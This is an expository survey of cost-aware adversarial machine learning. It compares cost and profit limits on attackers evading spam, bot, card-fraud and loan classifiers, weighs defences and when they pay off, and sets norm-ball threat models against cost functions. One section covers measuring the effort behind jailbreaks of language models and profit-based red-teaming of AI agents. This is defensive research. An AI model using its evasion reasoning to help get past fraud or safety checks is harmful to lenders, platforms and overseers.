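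Each cost class sets how far the attacker may move a feature, as a share of the feature's full range. In one version the limits were 12% for negligible cost, 6% for low, 3% for medium and zero for high. This attacker has no overall budget, so it can move every feature to its limit at once.

A decision tree sorts inputs by checking whether a feature is below some threshold. Ordinary training tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. For each threshold, the cost-aware method finds the examples that an attacker could move across it within the allowed limits, and assigns each one to whichever side makes the split worse. It then keeps the threshold with the best worst case.

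Suppose three legitimate tweets have values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 on some feature, and three malicious ones have 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups. But if anyone can lower the feature by 0.15 or raise it by 0.08, the tweets at 0.50 and 0.60 can both cross the threshold, and only four of the six are certain to be classified correctly. A threshold of 0.35 misclassifies the tweet at 0.50 even without an attack, but none of the other five can cross it. The method therefore picks 0.35, accepting one more error on unaltered data to have one fewer under attack.

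To test the models, the researchers added a cost function to Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack. Moving a feature across its full range cost 1 for changes in the negligible-cost class, 2 for low and 4 for medium. The attack could not make high-cost changes. The table compares ordinary training with two cost-aware models and three models from an older method that lets every feature move equally far.

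| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate tweets flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, limits of 8, 4, 2 and 0% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, limits of 12, 6, 3 and 0% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Same limit for all, 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for all, 5% | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| Same limit for all, 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |

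The researchers emphasized the third row, where evasion costs 10.6 times as much as under ordinary training. The second row looks like the better tradeoff, because its evasion cost is nearly the same and it has half the false alarms. The classifier in that row flagged about 1,460 of the 71,070 legitimate test tweets, compared with about 2,900 for the third row and about 630 for ordinary training.

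The models with the highest evasion costs in the table were trained without cost information. Using that information in training mainly let the owner get protection with fewer mistakes. This advantage is hard to measure exactly because the models with uniform limits were trained with an older algorithm. On four other datasets, where both algorithms used uniform limits, attackers had to make changes 25% larger on average to evade gradient-boosted trees trained with the newer algorithm. The difference in algorithms could account for much of the difference between 0.080 and 0.106.

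The evasion costs are also measured in units of feature range. Because the model doesn't include the spammer's gain, these costs can't show whether the attack would still be worthwhile.

### Attackers with a budget and attackers who want a profit

Kireev and colleagues brought the gain back. They defined two attackers, both of whom can query the classifier and see its score. The cost-bounded attacker makes any change that fools the classifier for no more than a fixed budget, which is the same for every input. The utility-bounded attacker makes a change only if

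gain − cost ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. At τ = 0 this is nearly the 2004 spammer, except that any attack that breaks even will do, whether or not it is the cheapest.

Suppose a fraudster needs a new payment card, which costs $20, to get a transaction approved. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of $10 never buys one, even for a transaction worth $2,000. With a budget of $30, the same attacker buys one for a transaction worth $15 and loses $5. A utility-bounded attacker with τ = 0 buys the card for the $2,000 transaction but not for the $15 one.

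Both attackers search greedily. At each step they try every permitted single-feature change and make the one that moves the score furthest per unit of cost. The 2004 spammer's shortcut used the same ratio, but an attacker facing decision trees or neural networks has to recalculate it after every step.

On the card transactions, the greedy attack had the same median cost as the cheapest possible attack, and its average cost was 1.8 times as high. A few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one did not raise the success rate.

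The researchers tested three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a neural network called TabNet) on three datasets.

| Data | Attacker's gain | Some of the prices |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots | Number of followers | $0.025 for likes per tweet, $2 for tweets sent |
| About 600,000 card transactions, some fraudulent | Transaction amount | $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain, $20 for the card type |
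| About 300,000 home-loan applications | Loan amount | $0.10 for the hour of application, $100 for car ownership, $1,000 for education |

The Twitter prices and the $20 price for a card were estimates based on darknet markets. The researchers assumed the other card-fraud prices and chose several of the loan prices only for illustration.

Their most elaborate price was for credit scores. In "piggybacking", an applicant pays someone with excellent credit to share an account. The researchers assumed that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the applicant's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x' then costs

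$10,000 × log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − x')]

Raising the score from 0.2 to 0.9 shrinks the shortfall from 0.8 to 0.1, which takes three halvings and costs $30,000. An increase of 0.1 costs about $3,200 when the score starts at 0.5, but about $34,600 when it starts at 0.89.

### How much profit limits an attack

These are the shares of attacks that succeeded on the first two datasets, averaged over the three classifiers:

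| Limit on the attacker | Twitter bots | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited spending | 87.0% | 68.2% |
| Larger fixed budget ($10,000 or $30) | 85.4% | 56.6% |
| Smaller fixed budget ($1,000 or $10) | 80.2% | 45.3% |
| Each attack must pay for itself | 21.6% | 56.2% |

On Twitter, about three quarters of the attacks that could succeed cost more than they brought in. Most cost less than $1,000, but the accounts had too few followers to justify the cost of the disguise.

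That result depends on the odd assumption that each follower is worth a dollar, because it compares costs in dollars with a gain in followers. The operator of a detected bot could also replace the account, and according to the price index from Cambridge, verifying a fake X account cost about 10 cents in 2025.

The card-fraud figures have a different problem. At the paper's prices, changing all three features costs $20.30, so a $30 budget should work as well as unlimited money. Yet the table gives a success rate of 56.6% for the $30 budget and 68.2% for unlimited money. A wider search that kept 100 candidates at each step got 56.5%, even with unlimited spending. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the drop from 68% to 56% probably has little to do with profit, because requiring each attack to pay for itself lowered the success rate by less than half a percentage point compared with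 the $30 budget.

Limiting attackers to $10 made little difference because the useful changes were cheap. Attackers could not afford a new card and could change only the device and the email domain, which cost 30 cents in total. Those two changes were enough for 45% of the attacks to succeed. Against the neural network, nearly every attack could succeed, and the average profit was $125.

### A separate budget for each example

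Adversarial training, like Li and Vorobeychik's retraining, teaches a classifier to classify altered examples correctly. The greedy search is too slow for this because it may query the classifier thousands of times per example. Kireev and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that treats categories as continuous quantities, so a device can be partly an Android phone and partly an iPhone. The simulated attacker repeatedly moves the example in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then pulls it back until the total cost is within budget.

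The approximation never overestimates an attack's cost, so it includes every attack that a real attacker could afford, along with some that nobody could carry out. Defending against these impossible inputs may make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

The defender gives every example the same budget when training against a cost-bounded attacker, but sets a separate budget for each example when training against a utility-bounded one. That budget is the example's gain minus τ, or zero if the result is negative. With τ at $500,000, an application for a $600,000 loan gets a budget of $100,000, and one for $300,000 gets none. A smaller τ means larger budgets and a stronger defence.

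Like Li and Vorobeychik's filters, these classifiers avoid the 2004 filter's weakness against undisguised spam, because the simulated attacker can always choose to change nothing.

The researchers compared their defences with a much simpler one, which is to ignore every feature an attacker can change.

| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features | Accuracy of guessing |
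|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Ignoring those features on the Twitter data lost only 0.2 percentage points and stopped every attack in the model, so the researchers didn't test adversarial training there. Doing the same on the loan data would discard most of what the classifier had learned.

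Training on costs worked when the defender's assumptions were right. Attackers generally evaded classifiers trained with a fixed budget only by spending more than that budget. On the card data, attackers evaded classifiers trained with a given τ only if they were willing to accept a smaller profit. The loan results were less consistent, but training with τ at $1 million cut the attackers' success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

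### When the defender assumes the wrong attacker

Kireev and colleagues also trained classifiers against one kind of attacker and tested them against the other. Training with separate budgets helped against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets, although it was designed for the other kind.

Training with one fixed budget was less reliable against attackers who wanted a profit. It helped on the card data, but at a budget of $30, which covers every possible change, accuracy fell so far that ignoring the three features would have been better. On the loan data it hardly helped, and with some budgets, including $4,000, attackers made a higher average profit than they did against an undefended classifier.

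This happens because a fixed budget doesn't suit loans of very different sizes. The paper doesn't trace the effect through individual features, but its prices suggest a mechanism. A budget of $4,000 buys a new phone number, a transferred car and a forged diploma, but covers less than half the price of one piggybacking deal. A classifier trained against that budget learns to rely less on the cheap features and so probably more on credit scores, but someone applying for a $500,000 loan can easily spend $30,000 on a credit score.

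The researchers averaged profit over successful attacks only, which may also explain part of the increase. Suppose five attackers make $200,000 each and five make $600,000 each. A defence that stops the first five raises the average from $400,000 to $600,000, but the total, which would matter more to a lender, falls from $4 million to $3 million.

Counting the whole loan as gain also makes sense only if the applicant never intends to repay. One who just wants approval gains much less and would presumably stop well short of $30,000.

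Kireev and colleagues recommended separate budgets when the defender doesn't know which attacker to expect. Separate budgets did better against profit-seeking attackers at the same accuracy, and neither method was clearly better against cost-bounded ones. However, the defender needs to know the costs and gains to set those budgets. A low estimate of the costs is safe, because a classifier that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher costs. By the same reasoning, the defender should estimate gains on the high side. Both precautions enlarge the budgets and tend to lower accuracy.

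In *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024), the defender lists the goals an attacker might have and trains against all of them. A longer list is less likely to omit the attacker's real goal, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the paper's experiments, standard adversarial training was much less effective against goal-driven attackers than training that accounted for their goals.

Most of these tests assume that the attacker's changes don't affect the gain. Kireev and colleagues dropped this assumption in a test on card fraud, where the attacker could raise a transaction's amount. All the defences still helped, but a smaller τ no longer reliably meant a stronger classifier. The test was mild, because each extra dollar of gain cost the attacker a dollar.

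Accounting fraud is a harder case, because there the alteration is itself what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) reports that in about half of the company-years it studied, a company could inflate its earnings by as much as 200% while its fraud-risk score fell by 15% on average. A budget calculated from the honest figures would be too small for such a company. (The attack doesn't get past auditors, who check the accounts separately.)

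### When a defence isn't worth having

A defence that lowers accuracy has a cost even when nobody attacks. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which both sides have initial costs, running costs and rewards. The attacker's initial costs include studying the target and building tools, and its running cost is the cost of each attack. The defender's initial costs come from collecting data and training a model, and its running cost comes from classifying each input.

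The attacker can fail in this game, and can also decide not to attack. Let O be the running cost of an attack, R₊ the reward for success and R₋ the penalty for failure. Attacking pays when the chance of success exceeds

(O + R₋)/(R₊ + R₋)

In the running spam example, the threshold is 2.5/4, or 62.5%, if failure carries no further penalty. This calculation leaves out the initial costs because Samsinger and colleagues assumed the attacker has already paid them.

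They thought this threshold would usually be close to zero, because attacks cost little and the law rarely punishes them. A rational attacker would then attack at every opportunity. This argument is less convincing for a spammer who rewrites every email separately, since the rewriting can cost about as much as delivery is worth.

The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a hardened one. Hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by Δacc and raises it on attacked inputs by Δrob. If the two models cost the same to run and all errors are equally bad, the rule is not to defend when the share of inputs that an attacker can alter is at most

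Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob)

If hardening lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 40 on attacked ones, it is worth using only when attackers control more than 8/48, or about 17%, of inputs. Samsinger and colleagues reported the same threshold for a well-known hardened image classifier, whose accuracy on unaltered images had fallen from 95.2% to 87.3%. For a second group of defences the threshold was about 10%, with a mildly hardened model best when attackers controlled between 10% and 30% of inputs and a more strongly hardened one best above that. Samsinger and colleagues thought the real share of attacked inputs might be as low as 1%, in which case none of these defences would be worth using.

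The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally bad. If missing an attacked input is k times as bad as misjudging an ordinary one, the same argument gives a threshold of Δacc/(Δacc + kΔrob). With k = 10, the threshold falls from 17% to 2%. If a spam filter's owner minds losing real mail ten times as much as receiving spam, k is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 67%.

The rule can also be applied to Kireev and colleagues' simple defence of ignoring changeable features. On the card data, that lost 7 points of ordinary accuracy. Attackers who insisted on breaking even would have cut the undefended classifiers' accuracy from 75.5% to about 33%, so the defence gained about 35 points under attack. The threshold is 7/42, or 17%. Only 3.5% of the transactions in this dataset are fraudulent, so with equally bad errors the defence isn't worthwhile even if every fraudster attacks.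 If missing a fraud is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 2%, and it is. (These are rough figures, because the published accuracies average over legitimate and fraudulent transactions.)

### Fraud and malware research since 2025

Recent work on fraud still often models attacks without accounting for money. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on four financial datasets, including the card transactions that Kireev and colleagues had used. The attacker could change each rescaled feature by up to 0.1, regardless of what the change would cost or what the transaction was worth. *FraudBench* leaves monetary and profit-based budgets to future work.

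Their limit excludes some changes that a fraudster could easily afford. The data record the type of payment card as entries of 0 or 1. Switching type changes an entry by 1, ten times the limit, so their attacker can never make this change. In Kireev and colleagues' model, the same switch costs $20.

Zeng and colleagues accounted for which records are valid and which fields an attacker controls. On a loan dataset, an attack that ignored these constraints produced about 4 valid evasions on average, because the altered repayments no longer matched the amount borrowed. When the attack corrected the repayment after each step, it produced 2,071. When it was also barred from changing fields such as credit-bureau records, it produced 2,832, presumably because it wasted fewer steps on invalid records.

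On the card data, the same restriction had the opposite effect, cutting valid evasions from about 94 to 4. Even this crude use of costs, in which a change is either free or impossible, can change the assessment of a classifier. For the three datasets with such rules, adversarial training was the best of the defences tried on the neural network.

Prices are missing partly for practical reasons. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) compared eight earlier papers on attacks against tabular data and found that only one, by Kireev and colleagues, measured cost in money. They objected that someone has to set those prices by hand for each new field. Their own measure combines the number of features changed with the size of the changes relative to each feature's normal spread, which a program can calculate from the data. It can't calculate from the same data that a new card costs 200 times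 as much as software that disguises a phone.

Other researchers consider the defender's costs. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) does not let its attacker alter audited fields, and measures the damage as expected financial loss. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system Amazon uses to decide which orders to approve and which to send to human investigators. The system works within limits such as how many investigations the company can carry out or how much it is prepared to lose to fraud.

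Studies of malware detection differ on whether to account for how hard each change is for the attacker. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) looks for the attack that changes the fewest features, so it counts every change equally. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) treats some changes as much easier than others. An attacker can easily pad a program with useless code but may struggle to alter other properties without the source code. The paper's detectors therefore use features chosen to be hard to change. They guarantee that a detected program stays detected under the modifications the paper considers, but not under others.

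*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that update themselves as malware changes, and concluded that adversarial training designed for attacks on images does not carry over to malware.

A defence can also change the costs it was trained on. If a lender stops relying on phone numbers, demand for fake ones may fall, and so may their price. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a decision-maker who is unsure what manipulation costs and whose choice of classifier affects those costs. In its simulations, a classifier trained to account for this effect did better than one trained as if costs were fixed, because the training could favour rules that made manipulation more expensive.

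### Effort as a measure of safety in language models

Evaluations of language models have begun to report how much effort an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds. These attacks are mostly jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The usual measure is the share of attempts that succeed, which counts a success on the first query the same as one that took hundreds. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that needed more queries.

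*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares attacks by the computing effort they require. It connects this to the "work factor" in traditional computer security, which is the effort that someone who already knows a system's design needs to break it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how many dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests in a given area.

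A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a success rate, but it leaves out what the attacker gains. The cost per use can also be far lower than this figure, since an attacker can reuse a jailbreak as a spammer reuses a template.

*Profit is the Red Team* (2026) tests AI agents in simulated economic dealings against an opponent that tries many strategies and keeps the most profitable ones. The opponent's profit measures how well the attack worked, so the researchers don't need a separate judge to decide whether the agent has been fooled.

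## Whether a norm ball is a special case of a cost function

*FraudBench* let an attacker change each feature of a transaction by up to 0.1 at no cost, while Kireev and colleagues had attackers pay for each change and compare the total with their gain. The first threat model, a ball of fixed radius, may just be a cost function with most of its detail removed. If so, a filter tested against a ball has been tested against only one, unusual kind of spammer.

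In both models, each input x has a feasible set, the altered versions that the attacker is able or willing to produce. In the cost model, this set contains every x' with W(x, x') < ΔU_A. In the norm-ball model, it contains every x' within distance ε of x. The norm ball is a special case of the cost model because at least two choices of cost and gain make these sets equal.

### Two costs that produce a ball

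The simplest choice makes every change inside the ball free and every other change impossible:

W(x, x') = 0 if the distance from x to x' is at most ε, and ∞ otherwise

If changes inside the ball have zero cost and changes outside it have infinite cost, an attacker with any positive gain is willing to make every change inside the ball and none outside it. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) studies a general game in which an attacker tries to raise a classifier's loss but incurs a cost for altering the data. With this zero-or-infinite cost, the game becomes ordinary adversarial training, in which the classifier minimizes the average, over all examples, of the worst loss within distance ε. The paper also assigns infinite cost to changing an example's true class, which prevents the attacker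 from doing so.

Dalvi and colleagues used a cost of this kind in 2004. In their Theorem 2.1, changing one message into another either costs the spammer one unit or is impossible. They stated without proof, for lack of space, that this game always has a Nash equilibrium that can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles that number, and the calculation requires the exact probability of every message, which limits the result's usefulness. If the permitted changes are those within distance ε and a delivered message is worth more than one unit, the profitable changes fill a ball. The theorem also covers any other list of permitted changes.

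But neither version fits the assumptions behind the adversary-aware filter. Suppose ε is 1 and a feature can take any value. The attacker can move it from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 2, but not from 0 to 2. The filter's theorem about testing changes one at a time requires the triangle inequality, which this cost violates. A ball with this cost is therefore a special case of the general 2004 game, but not of the version the filter was built for.

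The other choice charges a fixed price κ per unit of distance and holds the gain constant. A change is profitable when

κ · distance < ΔU_A, that is, when distance < ΔU_A/κ

With a gain of 4 and a cost of 0.5 per unit of distance, the attacker profits from any change inside a ball of radius 8 and breaks even on its surface. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) uses this cost function for people who respond to a classifier. The labels are +1 and −1, so moving from the worse label to the better one is worth 2, and a cost of c per unit gives a radius of 2/c.

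A cost proportional to L1, L2 or L∞ distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Only L1 distance is also a sum over features, as the 2004 model requires.

The two costs can produce the same ball but lead the attacker to make different choices within it. If every change in the ball is free, the attacker has no reason to prefer one version that passes the classifier over another, whereas if the cost increases with distance, the attacker sends the passing version closest to the original.

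### When the radius varies

The radius ΔU_A/κ is the same for every input only if the gain ΔU_A and the price κ are also the same for every input. Suppose three messages are worth 1, 4 and 20 to the spammer, and the price is still 0.5 per unit. The radii are then 2, 8 and 40. A single radius of 8 would overstate the danger to the filter from the first message and understate it from the third.

The separate budgets in Kireev and colleagues' defence vary in the same way, since each equals the gain minus the smallest acceptable profit τ. When τ is 2, the attacker does not alter the message worth 1, and the other two radii shrink to 4 and 36.

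Some models of strategic classification allow for such differences. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives each person a ball with its own radius. In an extension of the model in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), each step away from a person's true features has a cost of 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. People in the first group can profitably move two steps, and people in the second only one.

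No norm ball contains every profitable change if the gain grows faster than the cost as the change gets larger. Suppose a fraudster can increase the amount of a transaction, and each extra dollar costs 50 cents to arrange. The profit keeps growing with the amount, so an increase of any size is profitable.

### One radius for two different features

Even with a constant gain, a single price per unit is a poor description of most attackers. Suppose a delivered message is worth 4. The spammer can add words at 0.1 each, or cut some of the selling content, which loses 5 in sales for each unit cut. If a is the number of added words and b is the amount of content cut, a disguise is profitable when

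0.1a + 5b < 4

A spammer who only adds words breaks even at 40 words, and one who only cuts content breaks even at 0.8 units. On a graph with a on one axis and b on the other, the profitable disguises fill a long, thin triangle with an area of 16. This table compares the triangle with L1 balls of three sizes, counting only the part of each ball where words are added and content is cut.

| Radius of the ball | Area | Share of profitable disguises inside the ball | Share of the ball that is profitable |
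|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2% | 100% |
| 5.7 | 16 | 25% | 25% |
| 40 | 800 | 100% | 2% |

A ball of radius 0.8 is too small to include a message with even one whole word added. A defender who tests a filter only within that ball learns nothing about padding spam with extra words, which got every spam message past naive Bayes in the 2004 added-words test.

A ball of radius 40 covers all the padding but also includes cutting 40 units of content, which would cost the spammer 200 to gain 4. A message cut that heavily no longer sells anything and may look much like ordinary mail, so a filter that has to block it will probably block real mail too. The ball with the middle radius has the same area as the triangle, but it misses three quarters of the profitable disguises, and three quarters of what it includes is unprofitable.

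The defender can fix this example by measuring content in units fifty times smaller. A unit of either feature then costs 0.1, and the triangle exactly matches the relevant part of an L1 ball of radius 40. Nelson and colleagues' weights, which date from when spam researchers used such distances as costs, have the same effect.

Even a weighted norm can't represent different costs for a change and its reverse. Every norm ball is symmetric, so one that allows the spammer to add 39 words also allows them to remove 39. Kireev and colleagues gave each numerical feature different costs for raising and lowering it, so their set of allowed changes is asymmetric and isn't a norm ball.

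### How far the word "degenerate" fits

In mathematics, a degenerate case is one in which an object has lost some of its usual structure, such as a triangle whose three corners lie on one line. A cost function that makes every change either free or impossible is degenerate in this sense. It has no intermediate costs to weigh against the spammer's gain, so raising that gain from 4 to 400 has no effect.

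The proportional cost is less clearly degenerate. It still has a price and a gain, but the ball's radius depends only on their ratio. A gain of 4 at a price of 0.5 gives the same radius as a gain of 400 at a price of 50.

Using one radius for every input also assumes that every input is equally worth attacking. In the cost model, the attacker leaves an input alone when the gain is too low to make any change profitable, so the filter doesn't need to defend that input.

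Standard adversarial training also differs from the spam game in that it alters examples of every class, as if someone were also rewording people's legitimate mail to get it blocked. The 2004 spammer can't alter legitimate mail and would gain nothing from having it blocked. Getting the usual form of adversarial training out of the 2004 game therefore requires changing the attacker's abilities and gains as well as choosing a special cost function. Otherwise, the ball has to apply only to spam. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) keeps the asymmetry, since in its model manipulation harms the classifier only when the person's true label is negative.

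### Feasible sets of any shape

It would be wrong to conclude that a set of permitted changes is always a cruder description than a cost function. Suppose each message x has its own feasible set, of whatever shape its costs and gain produce:

B(x) = all x' with W(x, x') < ΔU_A(x)

The spammer can profitably get x past a filter exactly when the filter passes some message in B(x). So these sets are all we need from the costs and gains to determine which messages get through. The long triangle in the example is one such set. Conversely, any collection of sets corresponds to a cost function that makes changes free inside each set and impossible outside it.

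Research on strategic classification often uses similar sets. In the "manipulation graph" of *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, an arrow runs from x to x' if a person with features x can present them as x'. The person follows an arrow to a version the classifier accepts, if there is one, and otherwise keeps x. An arrow from x to x' doesn't require one back, so adding a word may be possible when removing it isn't. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) observes that the sets of versions reachable from each input completely define the graph, and studies how to learn the graph when it isn't known in advance.

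The norm ball's faults therefore come from its shape and its fixed radius. A defender who replaced it with a well-chosen set for each input would lose no information about which messages get through.

The cost function is still needed to predict which version of a message a spammer will send, because the feasible set alone doesn't show this. If a blocked message has two passing versions, with costs of 1 and 3, both are in the feasible set of a spammer with a gain of 4. The spammer in the 2004 paper always sends the version with cost 1, and the adversary-aware filter relies on this when it works back to the original messages.

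A defender who knows the prices can also calculate how the set changes when the gain does, while one who knows only the set would have to guess. If a bank rejects half of the spammer's payments and the gain falls from 4 to 2, the limits in the two-feature example drop to 20 words and 0.4 units of content.

The equivalence also requires the filter to be deterministic. Suppose one version of a message costs 0.5 and has a 50% chance of passing, while another costs 3 and has a 90% chance. With a gain of 4, the expected profits are 1.5 and 0.6, so the spammer prefers the version that is less likely to pass. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* accordingly describes its one-step and two-step neighbourhoods as responses to deterministic classifiers. The simple argument about sets does not cover an owner who chooses between filters at random, as in the equilibrium described earlier.

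### When a ball is good enough

The best defence of the norm ball is that it doesn't have to match the attacker's real costs. It only has to contain every change that pays. Suppose that for every input and every change,

W(x, x') ≥ κ · distance, and ΔU_A(x) ≤ κε

If a change is profitable, then κ · distance ≤ W(x, x') < ΔU_A(x) ≤ κε, so its distance is less than ε and it lies inside the ball. A filter that blocks every altered version of a spam message within distance ε therefore stops every profitable attack on it. The defender needs only a lower bound on the costs and an upper bound on the gains, so the true costs can be irregular, such as being asymmetric or not adding up over features.

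In the two-feature example, the cost is always at least 0.1 per unit of L1 distance, because changing words costs exactly that and changing content costs more. With a gain of 4, the covering ball therefore has a radius of 4/0.1 = 40, and 98% of it is unprofitable.

The smaller ball is useful for a similar reason. The cost is never more than 5 per unit of distance, so every change within a distance of 0.8 costs less than 4. Any evasion a tester finds within that distance is therefore certainly profitable, which proves the filter unsafe. If there is no evasion within 40, the filter is safe. If the nearest evasion is between 0.8 and 40 away, the tester has to know the actual prices to tell whether the filter is safe.

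Often no covering ball exists. The price κ has to be as low as the cheapest change, and a spammer with a scheduling program can alter a message's hour of arrival at no cost. This makes κ zero, so no finite radius is large enough. In practice, the defender would have to leave such a feature out of the distance and check each of its values separately. The radius also has to be large enough for the most valuable input, so if gains range from 1 to 20, the ball around every message must be sized for the message worth 20.

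Kireev and colleagues reject Lp distances as descriptions of attackers, but their own defence uses the covering argument. Their approximation never overestimates a cost, because it assigns every switch within a categorical feature, such as device type, the cost of the cheapest switch available. For categorical features, the result is an L1 ball in a space of encoded inputs, with a weight for each feature. They chose it because a computer can quickly project a point outside such a ball onto its surface.

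Defending against more attacks than necessary lowers accuracy. Adding possible attacks can never reduce the lowest worst-case error that a classifier can achieve, and it usually raises it. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, a network trained without attacks classified 93.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 79.8% after adversarial training in a norm ball. The loss was much smaller in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), where training against changes within a limited L2 distance lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93.1% to 90.1%. The loss depends on the size and type of ball, so choosing a generous radius for safety can reduce accuracy substantially.

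### Maximizing the filter's loss or the attacker's profit

The norm ball defines which perturbations the attacker can make. Adversarial training also assumes that the attacker wants to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible.

In the two-feature example, suppose a message is 2.0 over the filter's threshold. Each added word lowers its score by 0.1, and each unit of content cut lowers it by 2. A profit-maximizing spammer adds 20 words at a cost of 2, gets the message through and nets 2. An attacker who maximizes the filter's loss within a ball of radius 40 cuts 40 units of content. This lowers the score by 80, but at the spammer's prices it costs 200.

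The difference doesn't matter if the filter can block every message in the norm ball. Otherwise, training concentrates on messages stripped of their sales pitch, while the spam that arrives has 20 extra words.

Spam researchers raised this objection early. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) modelled the filter and the spammers as players whose interests conflict but are not exact opposites. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) warns that treating the contest as zero-sum, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, can produce overly pessimistic classifiers. It adds that even a non-zero-sum game may be too pessimistic if it assumes the attacker always moves second and knows the filter completely.

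Sometimes the two sides' interests only appear to differ. Dritsoula and colleagues showed that the attacker and defender in their game choose exactly as they would in a zero-sum game, even though the defender also loses from false alarms and the attacker's payoff doesn't depend on them. The attacker can't affect that loss, so adding an equal amount to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing any of the attacker's decisions.

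The same reasoning applies to the 2004 game if both sides choose simultaneously. In the 2004 tests, each delivered spam was worth 20 to the spammer and left the owner 2 worse off than blocking it would have. Dividing the spammer's figures by 10 puts the two on the same scale without changing what the spammer prefers. The only other mismatch is the cost of the changes, which the spammer pays and the owner doesn't receive. Because the choices are simultaneous, the owner's filter can't affect what the spammer spends, so crediting that amount to the owner doesn't change which filter is best.

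With the false-alarm adjustment also in place, the game is zero-sum, and the profit-seeking spammer behaves exactly like one who maximizes the owner's loss minus a tenth of the cost of the changes. In a two-class game, then, the norm-ball model's main flaw is that it omits the cost of each change. Assuming that the attacker is hostile adds little error by itself.

This equivalence no longer holds if the owner commits to a filter first. The owner would then be choosing partly to make spammers spend money. An owner who cares only about delivered spam, however, has no preference between a filter that the spammer can evade for 1 and one that takes 3.9 to evade when the spammer's gain is 4, since the message arrives either way.

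With more than two classes, the attacker's goal matters even when the allowed changes stay the same. *Adversaries With Incentives* compares attackers who can all make the same small changes to an image but profit from different mistakes. Someone tampering with road signs may benefit if a classifier labels a stop sign "yield" but not if it confuses two other signs.

If every attacker's gains lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who gains 1 from any error wants every error that any other attacker could want. Standard adversarial training defends against this attacker, who has the worst possible goal. The adversarially trained network classified 45.5% of images correctly against this attacker. Its average accuracy was 69.9% when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label for each true class, and 58.5% when the attacker would accept any of three.

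The next table shows what the defender can gain by knowing the attacker's goal. One attacker benefits only from drastic mistakes, such as classifying an animal as a vehicle, and the other benefits from any mistake.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacker who wants drastic mistakes | Attacker who wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks causing drastic mistakes | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
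| Attacks causing any mistake | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Knowing the attacker's goal improved accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points on both unaltered and attacked images, but accuracy fell by 12 points when the defender was wrong about the goal. The benefit was also smaller when the attacker wanted mistakes within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat. Training for that goal raised accuracy by about 3 points under attack and lowered it by 1 on unaltered images, probably because ordinary attacks already tend to cause mistakes of that kind.

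On tabular data, it may matter less whether an attacker with a fixed budget maximizes profit or accepts any successful change. Kireev and colleagues briefly tried the profit-maximizing attacker at one budget, and the results barely differed from those for the other attacker.

### Charging for distance or limiting it

An attacker who maximizes loss minus a charge for each change is also useful in training. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the limit on distance with a price. For each example x, their attacker looks for the altered version x' that maximizes

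ℓ(x') − γ · c(x, x')

where ℓ is the classifier's loss, c is the cost of the change (usually the squared distance) and γ is the price. They call training in a norm ball "a constrained version" of this problem.

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the attacker alters the same inputs whether the cost of a change is penalized or capped. Under the penalty, the attacker alters a correctly classified x only if some successful change has c(x, x') < 1/γ. This condition again defines a ball, with the loss in place of the gain. The two approaches differ when the loss is larger for a confident mistake than for a marginal one, as it usually is in training.

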